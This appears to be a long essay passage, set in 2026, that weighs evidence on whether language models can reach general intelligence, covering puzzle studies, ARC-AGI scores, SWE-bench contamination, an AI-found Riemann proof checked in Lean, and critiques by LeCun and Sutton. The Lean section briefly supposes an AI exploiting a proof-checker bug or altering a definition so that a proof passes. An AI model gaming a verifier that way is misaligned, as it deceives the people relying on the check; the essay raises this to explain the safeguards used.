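In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which sceptics took as strong support. They gave models four puzzles whose difficulty an experimenter can raise one step at a time, and checked every move with a simulator. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, the player moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the $n-1$ back on top of it. The number of moves $M$ therefore satisfies

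$$M(n)=2M(n-1)+1,\qquad M(1)=1,\qquad\text{so}\quad M(n)=2^n-1$$

Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023, and twenty take more than a million.

The Apple researchers compared models that write out long reasoning before they answer with similar models that answer directly. The direct models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning helped on harder ones, but past a certain difficulty the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, though they were well within their length limit. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle did not prevent the failure. Marcus titled his commentary on the paper "A knockout blow for LLMs?"

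Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The experiment required a full list of moves, and 15 disks need 32,767 of them, more than the models could fit in one answer. Another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the researchers counted the models as failing these instances. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they could write it.

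Including unsolvable instances was clearly a mistake. The output limit explains less, because the models were already failing at sizes whose answers would fit. But accuracy can fall without reasoning breaking down. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, its chance of getting all $2^n-1$ moves right for $n$ disks is $0.999^{2^n-1}$, which is 77% for eight disks, 36% for ten and practically zero for fifteen. Such compounding errors don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. The study gave good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures by hand, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't work out the procedure.

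### Chollet's ARC tests

Chollet's own tests require the solver to find a rule it has not met before. In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same rule to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed shape, for example, or to reflect a pattern. The tasks assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Memorised answers are of little use because each task has its own rule and the organisers keep the test tasks hidden.

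People find the tasks easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the hidden tasks of the first version scored 97% and 98%. At least two untrained members of the public solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grids. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with the puzzle games that GPT-6 Astra later mastered.

For years the scores supported Chollet. Enlarging models through pre-training barely helped, and as late as March 2026 models that answered without a reasoning stage still did poorly on the first version. Reasoning before answering made the difference. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on ARC-AGI-1, or 87% with more computing power, though it managed only about 4% in early trials of ARC-AGI-2. In spring 2026 the pattern repeated: *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post, reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude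 Opus 4.7 on the new games. ARC Prize's *Results* lists what followed:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
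| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, is the best evidence here for Chollet's view. It nearly solved the first version of the test and did well on the second, but almost none of that success carried over to the games. Developers can train on the public tasks and generate thousands more like them, so a high score may partly reflect practice with the format. Practice can't fully explain the leading models' results, though, because they had to work out hidden games. They did this within six months of the test's release, whereas the first version had gone unsolved for five years.

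The way GPT-6 Astra played is relevant to the argument that AI needs symbols. ARC Prize found that the model kept notes in its own compact algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were and which actions to take in what order. In a separate setup that let it run code, it began a maze game by writing a navigation program, added programs for combat and for the guards' patrols, and wrote another to check its predictions against what happened. This is close to the program search that Chollet recommended. He seems to have been right about its value, but a language model could do it without engineers building a separate search system.

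### Test answers in the training data

High scores are weaker evidence when a model may have seen the answers, a problem called contamination. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, became the standard coding test after OpenAI released it in 2024. The model gets a description of the bug and the unfixed code, and passes if its fix satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

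OpenAI's staff examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found material flaws in 59.4%. Some tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for fixes to bugs that the description left out. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set. The reviewers found about 82 flawed problems, which is 16% of the 500 in the set. A model that solved all the other problems but none of these would score about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

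Flawed tests of this kind make models look worse than they are, but contamination has the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Its written reasoning for one of them included a parameter from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the problems. All three could reproduce details of some of them, and Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced its description and the exact fix.

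Landgrebe and Smith use the audit to dismiss benchmark evidence for general intelligence. They point out that leading models scored about 23% on a replacement test, SWE-bench Pro, when it was released, while comparable models scored above 70% on the old one. They concede that the new problems were also harder. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found flaws that broke about 30% of the 731 public problems in the new test.

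The audit is a good reason to distrust exact scores on public tests and to ignore small gains near the top. It is not evidence that models can't program, because many of the failures it examined were caused by faulty tests. It also doesn't affect results on problems that nobody had solved, because their solutions could not have been in the training data.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

AI systems produced many such results in the autumn of 2026. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle, and mathematicians had proved it in three dimensions only the year before.

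In November OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that the fastest possible method for multiplying two large $n$-by-$n$ tables of numbers takes about $n^{2.25}$ steps. As Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to end at 2. A model that only repeated the opinions in its training data would therefore have given the wrong number.

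The most famous result is the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859. Near a large number $x$, about one number in $\ln x$ is prime. Adding up these odds gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to $n$, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is never wrong by much more than $\sqrt{n}$. For a trillion, that is an error of about a million in a count of 38 billion. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

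Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by a fixed rule from the axioms or earlier steps. A single wrong sign makes the kernel reject the step, even if the proof is confidently written or resembles a published one. A formal proof covers every case the theorem mentions, whereas the tests in SWE-bench check a program on a few cases.

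A proof that a computer accepts may still not prove the intended statement. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out the necessary checks in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's proof passed all four. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, so Claude had not changed a definition to make the problem easy. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, which guards against a bug in any one of them.

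These precautions are necessary. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug. Three of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October have been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. Buzzard, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), also warned that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result.

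Checking excludes faulty answers, but a memorised proof would also pass. The problem was open, which rules out memorisation. The one possible exception is a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who worked without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians. The draft became public only after Alpöge's announcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as a distinct approach that is far from ready.

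The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof must give people insight and that Alpöge's so far gives very little. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), still rests on thirteen statements it does not prove. De Toffoli and Duede's complaint about what mathematicians have gained is serious, but it is not an objection to the claim that a machine found a valid route to a result nobody had reached.

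### Which version of the argument survives

These results refute the claim that language models cannot solve a problem unless its solution, or a similar one, is in their training data. A defender of the claim could answer that the proofs only combine known techniques. Marcus reports no new concepts in the Riemann proof so far, and it draws on a great deal of existing number theory. Yet Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that Terence Tao said in March that the problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If connecting known areas on that scale counts as interpolation, then interpolation is enough to solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics, and the argument no longer implies much of a limit on what language models can do.

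Some of the work also looks new to experts. Another October proof settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well a computer can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

Marcus accepts the Riemann result and calls it "truly, genuinely amazing". *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) gives much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance over several months, and to Lean and Mathlib, symbolic tools that people built by hand. The point about guidance is fair for this proof, because Alpöge chose which two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, though by his own account Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. It is less persuasive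 for OpenAI's October results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting by Quanta that most of those results came from a single prompt.

Marcus has a stronger case on symbolic tools. A network that must answer at once, without room to reason or software to run, still does badly on Chollet's first test, and nobody has shown that such a network could prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude used Lean to find out which of its attempts were wrong. But Lean can only fill in routine steps, so the strategy had to come from Claude and Alpöge. The evidence therefore suggests that networks benefit greatly from symbolic tools, but it counts against the view that something other than a network must do the creative part.

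Marcus still doubts that the methods behind the proof will transfer to other fields. Mathlib contains over two million lines of formal mathematics, and biology and business have nothing like it, so he compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess, which did not generalise to much else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, sees a similar limit. He expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Marcus thinks most of what people want from AI falls outside that category, but Yudkowsky stresses that it includes making better AI.

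## Whether intelligence needs a model of the physical world

Yann LeCun thinks language models are a dead end, and he could accept every proof of autumn 2026 without changing his mind. He thinks they do well at mathematics and coding because reasoning in those fields is largely symbol manipulation, and he expects them to fail at most other things. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was Meta's chief AI scientist until he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). His new company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), is trying to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. It raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

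### The argument in premises

LeCun explained his case at length to an investor whose fund backs AMI, Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*. In steps, it runs:

1. Text carries too little information about the physical world for a system to learn how that world works.
2. Predicting the next symbol suits text, but not video and other sensor data, which are continuous and full of unpredictable detail.
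3. Acting intelligently requires a world model, which takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow.
4. Language models have no world model, and premises 1 and 2 explain why more training will not give them one.
5. So they cannot reach the competence of a cat, let alone a person.

LeCun supports premise 1 with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying about one byte a second, so two eyes deliver roughly $10^{14}$ bytes in that time. Developers train a large model on about the same amount of text, which a person would need some 400,000 years to read.

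The two totals are about equal, so they don't show that text contains less. Bytes are also a poor measure of content, because what a child sees barely changes from one moment to the next, while a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that humanity took tens of thousands of years to get from retinal images to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. He adds that he has seen nothing like that process in deep learning. But a model trained on text containing the equations does not have to repeat the process. People born blind also grow up intelligent without any of the visual data that LeCun counts.

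LeCun's own research weakens the premise further. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) compared networks trained only on text with DINOv2, a network trained only on images. Using about a thousand images with matching texts, it measured how many of each text's ten nearest neighbours in the text network were also among the matching image's ten nearest neighbours in DINOv2. Chance would give about 1%. A language model with 72 billion parameters reached 15.4%, and a small text network trained by LeCun's preferred method reached 18.4%. Text therefore contains a good deal of information about how the world looks, though far from everything. Balestriero and LeCun mainly object that next-word prediction extracts this information inefficiently, needing 42 times as many training samples as LeCun's method to reach the same match. The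 leading language models are now also trained on images, so premise 1 no longer describes them.

LeCun's example of a pen balanced on a hand illustrates premise 2. Anyone can predict that the pen will fall, but not in which direction. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video and give each one a probability, as a language model does with tokens. If a network is instead trained to predict pixels by minimising squared error, the prediction with the lowest expected error is a blur of all the ways the pen might fall, which doesn't match any of them. LeCun says he spent ten years failing with such methods.

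Newer video generators avoid the blur by producing one sharp outcome at a time. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a model that generates up to a minute of video while keeping the scene consistent in three dimensions, and improves with more computing power. LeCun replies that these systems merely invent plausible details. Generating those details is wasteful if a robot only needs to know that the pen will fall, but a planner could still sample several futures and choose an action that works in most of them. Premise 2 is therefore better read as a claim that predicting in such detail is inefficient.

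Premise 4 is the weakest. LeCun says language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. But GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to test its predictions in one of ARC Prize's games, and that program is a world model by the definition LeCun gave in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), although the world it modeled was simple and deterministic. LeCun also calls written-out reasoning a "very, very inefficient" way to search for an answer. That may be true, but an inefficient search can still find one.

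### How a JEPA differs from next-word prediction

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a summary of what will happen instead of the full detail. For a robot with a camera, training works like this:

1. A network called the encoder turns the current image into a list of numbers, $z_t$.
2. The encoder does the same to the next image, giving $z_{t+1}$.
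3. A second network, the predictor $F$, takes $z_t$ and the robot's action $a_t$ and guesses $z_{t+1}$.
4. Training adjusts both networks to shrink the error in the guess.

The quantity to minimise is

$$\lVert F(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda R$$

A language model's target is fixed by the text it is trained on, whereas a JEPA's encoder helps to set its own target. The encoder can therefore reduce the error by leaving out details that the predictor cannot predict, such as the direction in which the pen falls. It could also eliminate the error by giving every image the same numbers, but the predictions would then be useless. The term $R$ prevents this by penalising the encoder unless its outputs are well spread out, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

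To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, generates many possible sequences of actions, and uses the predictor to find one that should end close to the goal. It carries out the first few actions, observes the result and makes a new plan. Language models can produce actions without this search, which is why LeCun considers agents built on them unsafe.

### What AMI Labs has published

AMI's clearest result is on long plans. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver et al., 2026) stacks several JEPAs so that each level predicts further ahead than the one below. In a simulated maze, the top level plans a rough route for a four-legged robot, and its first predicted state becomes the goal for the level below, which plans in finer detail. The higher levels learned to keep the robot's position and discard the pose of its legs, as LeCun's theory implies. Success rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three,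 and planning took less computing power. The abstraction itself helped, since making all levels share one representation roughly halved the success rate.

The gains were uneven. Adding a fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63%, and the system did badly at pushing a block when it used three levels, probably because the training recordings were too short. Zhang and colleagues also planned from recordings of real robots, but they have not yet let the method control a physical robot and correct itself as it goes.

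*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trained a single model both to propose actions and to predict their results. On long tasks it succeeded 46.2% of the time, compared with 10.9% for earlier JEPAs. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), from LeCun's former employer Meta, presents the largest JEPA predictor. It trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on some 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, and found that prediction error falls predictably with more computing power, as it does for language models. On a real robot arm, only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping an object.

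AMI's researchers still use language models. In *Platonic Reasoning*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) connected encoders for data such as physics simulations to a language model, which then answered questions about that data. With ten labelled examples to link the two, the combination scored 66.2, against 51.3 for an open model that received the simulations as input and was trained on the same examples. Existing models did better on photographs and sounds, which they already handle. LeCun may therefore be right that encoders trained on raw data add something, but the language model in this system supplies the reasoning he says language models lack.

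None of this work has yet produced a system as competent as a cat. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Rabbat, who leads AMI's work on world models, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase".

### Whether errors accumulate

LeCun has another argument, which would apply even to a language model that understood the world well. AI Scroll's *The Man Who Raised $1 Billion* gives the formula, which is the Tower of Hanoi calculation in general form. If each of $n$ steps goes wrong with probability $e$, the probability that all are right is

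$$P=(1-e)^n$$

With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$. For 500 steps, it is below 1%. On this view, a long enough answer or task will almost certainly fail, however good each step is.

The formula assumes that a single error ruins the whole task, but models often detect and correct their mistakes. If a model corrects 90% of its errors, a 1% error rate leaves lasting errors in only 0.1% of steps, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines. If each line had even a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, the chance of finishing without corrections would have been about one in 24 million. Claude could complete the proof because Lean, a proof checker, reported each mistake and Claude could try again. A model without such a checker has to detect its own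 errors, which is harder.

Errors can accumulate in world models as they do in language models. Zhang and colleagues write that prediction errors compound when a model plans in many small steps, and *WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes how a bad subgoal at the top of a hierarchy can misdirect every level below it. The remedies also resemble those for language models. Zholus and colleagues train their model partly on its own predictions so that it learns to tolerate its errors, and planners take new observations after every few actions.

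The philosopher Toby Ord applied a similar idea to AI agents in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in skilled-human time. Success then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, like a radioactive substance decaying. If $T_{50}$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, its horizon at success rate $p$ is

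$$T_p=T_{50}\,\log_2(1/p)$$

In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models have a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, meaning they succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. Under Ord's formula, that horizon shrinks to about 9 hours at 80% success and 23 minutes at 99%. An agent that can often finish three days' work may therefore be too unreliable to do half-hour jobs unsupervised when a mistake would have serious consequences.

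Measured horizons fit the formula only roughly. In early 2025 METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%, where the formula predicts 19. The fit was much worse for Claude Opus 4.5 later that year. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the formula predicts 93 minutes at 80%, but METR measured 27. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If a model nearly always succeeds at some kinds of task and nearly always fails at others, its average success falls more gradually with length than Ord's curve predicts. At Opus 4.5's ratio, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean only about two and a half hours at 80%. The 99% figure is the least certain, because measuring it would take hundreds of tasks with almost no faulty tests.

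Ord's model therefore supports part of LeCun's worry, since the tasks AI can complete with high reliability are much shorter than those it can complete half the time. But the model does not support a fixed limit on task length. METR's 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so under Ord's assumption the failure rate per hour of work has since fallen about 27-fold.

### Robots and driverless cars

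At a Paris conference in July 2026, LeCun said that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as industrial video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. He cited the lack of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars. Two tests in November are evidence against a claim this strong.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That success rate is substantial but far from dependable, and a simulation leaves out much of the friction, wear and clutter of a real room.

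The other test took place in a factory. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Google built earlier models in this series by training its Gemini language model further on robot data. Gamble argues that this approach suffers from scarce data and transfers poorly between robots. The trial was a proof of concept for one kind of job. If 96% is the success rate for each part and failures are independent, the robot would handle 17 parts in a row without a failure only about half the time, so its usefulness depends on whether it can recover from failures such as dropped parts.

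LeCun is right that no car has reached level 5, the ability to drive itself everywhere a person could. But level 4 cars, which need no driver within areas their operator has chosen, are in regular service. Waymo, the largest American operator, said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. Its cars are specialised systems and can ask remote staff for advice, so they are weak evidence about what language models can do. They do show that a machine can do a difficult physical job without a cat's all-round competence. LeCun also rejects the idea of "general" intelligence because he thinks abilities are specialised, so it is odd for him to rank cats above language models on a single scale.

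### Office work without physical skill

Whether physical clumsiness would rule out AGI depends on the definition. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI count only non-physical tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues measure cognitive abilities, so a system could meet either standard without being able to load a dishwasher. OpenAI's charter requires outperforming people at "most economically valuable work". Dingel and Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) that 37% of American jobs, which pay 46% of wages, can be done entirely from home. If wages measure value, an AI that outperformed people at all of those jobs but could do no others would narrowly miss the charter's definition.

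LeCun goes further and argues that a system without an understanding of the physical world will lack the common sense that office work requires. This understanding is different from physical skill, since a paralysed engineer can understand a machine without being able to touch it. Supporting LeCun's claim would require tracing AI's failures at office work to ignorance of the physical world. Some failures on freelance projects involve perception, such as the inability to transcribe music, but better training on sound might fix that without a general model of the world. On present evidence, poor physical skill would keep AI out of many jobs, but it would not stop AI from becoming generally capable at computer work, including designing better robots.

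## Learning from experience, and the need for a new method

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in June 2025 that language models cannot learn on the job as people do, and that this ability makes people useful at work more than raw intelligence does. A company doesn't expect much from a new video editor in the first week, for example, but by the sixth month the editor knows which jokes the host likes to keep and which guests need heavy cutting, mostly without anyone having written it down. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools that used language models to tidy transcripts and pick clips. The models did these jobs at a level he rated "5/10" and never got better, so he kept hiring people.

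Patel compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by giving each student only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has to play from those instructions alone. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became. Patel guessed that if AI progress stopped with these models, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

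Others in the field agreed. In an October 2025 interview that the programmer Simon Willison highlighted, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, judged agents by whether one would hire them as an employee or intern, and expected them to take about a decade to reach that standard. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, also sided with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic.

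### Four ways to learn a job

Continual learning means gaining lasting skills and knowledge during use, after the main training has ended. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of this ability, distinguishes two places where an agent can keep what it learns: the model's parameters, $\theta$, and whatever the surrounding software has stored, $s$. Experience can change either or both.

On Monday the host rewrites three of the AI's captions, and the fourth one suits him. The AI has learned from his corrections, which are now in its prompt. Patel found that models learn well this way when he co-wrote essays with them. But the model's parameters haven't changed, so the lesson is lost when the session ends.

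Stored notes preserve part of what the AI learns. The software saves "the host dislikes puns" and adds it to Tuesday's prompt, so $s$ changes and $\theta$ stays fixed. Anything the notes leave out is lost. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, summarises long sessions to save space. Patel says it would often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

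Further training changes $\theta$. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed describes how the company Cursor collects data from many users of its code-completion tool and updates the model in one batch. He counts this as a limited kind of continual learning. Such an update could make the AI a better editor for everyone, but one host's dislike of puns would barely affect it when combined with thousands of other people's preferences.

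A true continual learner would learn from its work while doing it, retain what it learned for months, and stay as good as before at everything else. The last condition is difficult to meet because many skills depend on the same parameters, and an update that fixes one can damage others. Researchers have known since 1989 that training a network on new material can overwrite what it learned earlier, which they call catastrophic forgetting.

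### Sutton's case against language models

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks language models are a dead end. His argument, from Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* and the later conversation with Javed, runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and an agent learns to achieve them by acting and seeing what happens.
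2. A language model learns from examples of what people said, which do not show whether an action worked.
3. The world is vastly more complex than any agent or training set, so every agent will keep meeting things it has not learned.
4. A language model's parameters do not change when it meets them.
5. So systems that learn from experience throughout their lives will overtake language models.

Premise 2 describes pre-training but leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows it. Patel pointed out that reinforcement learning gives models a goal, such as getting a mathematics problem right. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because its rules are known, whereas an agent in the world has to discover the consequences of its actions.

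Premise 3, which Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis, fits the editor well. Sutton observes that nobody can generate artificial training data about what is going on in another person's mind, and that includes the host's taste. But the premise shows only that learning must continue, not that it must change the parameters. If good enough notes made the editor excellent by the sixth month, it would hardly matter that $\theta$ had stayed the same.

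Patel also asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing in principle prevents it, but he expects it to fail because, in the past, AI researchers who began with human knowledge became attached to it and lost to those who relied on learning and computing power. That is a reason to doubt that particular laboratories will succeed, but it doesn't identify anything a language model cannot do.

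Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay, doubts that the obstacle is a fundamental difference between how people and models learn. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt suspected that some simple further training would already enable models to handle Patel's podcast tasks, and that companies hadn't made such training easy to use because other weaknesses mattered more.

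Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build their alternative. They want to give every parameter its own learned step size, so that most parameters barely change when the network trains on a new example. Their algorithm also keeps adding new, randomly initialised units, because ordinary training uses up the variety a network starts with. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with these methods. Javed says developers would have to train a new foundation model from scratch to benefit. The two hope to have the method working well within a couple of years.

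### How much experience people and models need

Even a model that learned continually would make a poor employee if it needed a million corrections to change one habit. It would also need sample efficiency, the ability to acquire a skill from little data or experience. According to *Baby Scale* (2026), children receive between $10^7$ and $10^8$ words in early development, while developers often train large models on $10^{12}$ to $10^{13}$, which is ten thousand to a million times as many.

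Children also learn words faster as they get older. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, studied parents' repeated reports of the words that 1,841 young children could say. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to $t^{\kappa}$, where $t$ is the child's age. If $\kappa=1$, every hour of speech counts equally. He estimated $\kappa$ at 10.6 to 13.3, which means the odds multiply by more than 1,500 between a child's first and second birthdays. Small language models he trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had exponents of about 1.

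One likely reason for the acceleration is that older children use the language they know to work out new words. Large models can also do this within a prompt, but Frank notes that they typically gain this ability only after training on far more words than a child hears.

One objection to the comparison is that it ignores evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to store what a large model learns from text. Evolution must mainly have supplied instincts and a good way of learning. Patel and Sutton think AI still needs a better way of learning, so the objection helps explain the gap but doesn't reduce it.

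Another objection is that pre-training is the model's equivalent of childhood. The new editor has been watching videos for 25 years, so a fair comparison would start on the first day of work. Patel's *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026) tries to account for this by comparing how people and machines learn to drive. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and Patel calculates that even with 16 years of physical experience added, this is at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla needed. But those companies were building specialised systems to a commercial safety standard, so the example doesn't show how quickly a general model learns a skill after pre-training.

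ARC Prize's puzzle games, which GPT-6 Astra played efficiently, are closer to such a test. But they are short, self-contained tasks whose lessons fit in a prompt, which makes them very different from a job that takes six months to learn.

Poor sample efficiency also matters less when developers can copy the learner. If an AI needs a thousand times as much experience as a person to learn captioning, the extra experience is small when spread across a million working copies. Copying doesn't help with learning one particular host's taste, because only one copy needs to know it.

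### What the 2026 tests found

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much AI systems gain from experience across six kinds of work. In one, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels, using up to 15 exploratory queries for each. A system that learns the labels should need fewer queries as it goes. Halfway through, the researchers reorganise the database, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

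They ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem, and calculated the gain

$$\hat g=\frac{\bar r_{\text{experienced}}-\bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible average. A gain of 100% would mean that experience had closed the whole gap to a perfect score. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history left in the prompt. Elaborate memory software often did worse. With GPT-5.4, the plain history produced a gain of 20.1%, while a system called ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% at more than three times the cost. Systems often clung to mistaken early beliefs after feedback had shown them to be wrong. Asawa and colleagues did not test methods that change the parameters.

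The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October, is more like a job. It has 120 series of five assignments, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one series, an engineer looks after an ageing chip design. The engineer first lists the fixes made to newer versions, then uses that list in later assignments to diagnose a faulty counter, write patches, get security approval and warn customers. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 28 of the 120 series, with one chance to revise each assignment.

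These scores probably understate what the agents can do, because grading errors are more likely to fail good work than to pass flawed work. A submission must meet every item on its checklist, so one wrong mark can fail good work, while flawed work passes only if the AI grader misses every flaw. The checklists average 27 items, and the grader agreed with people on 96.9% of items. If its errors were independent, it would misjudge at least one item in more than half of all submissions.

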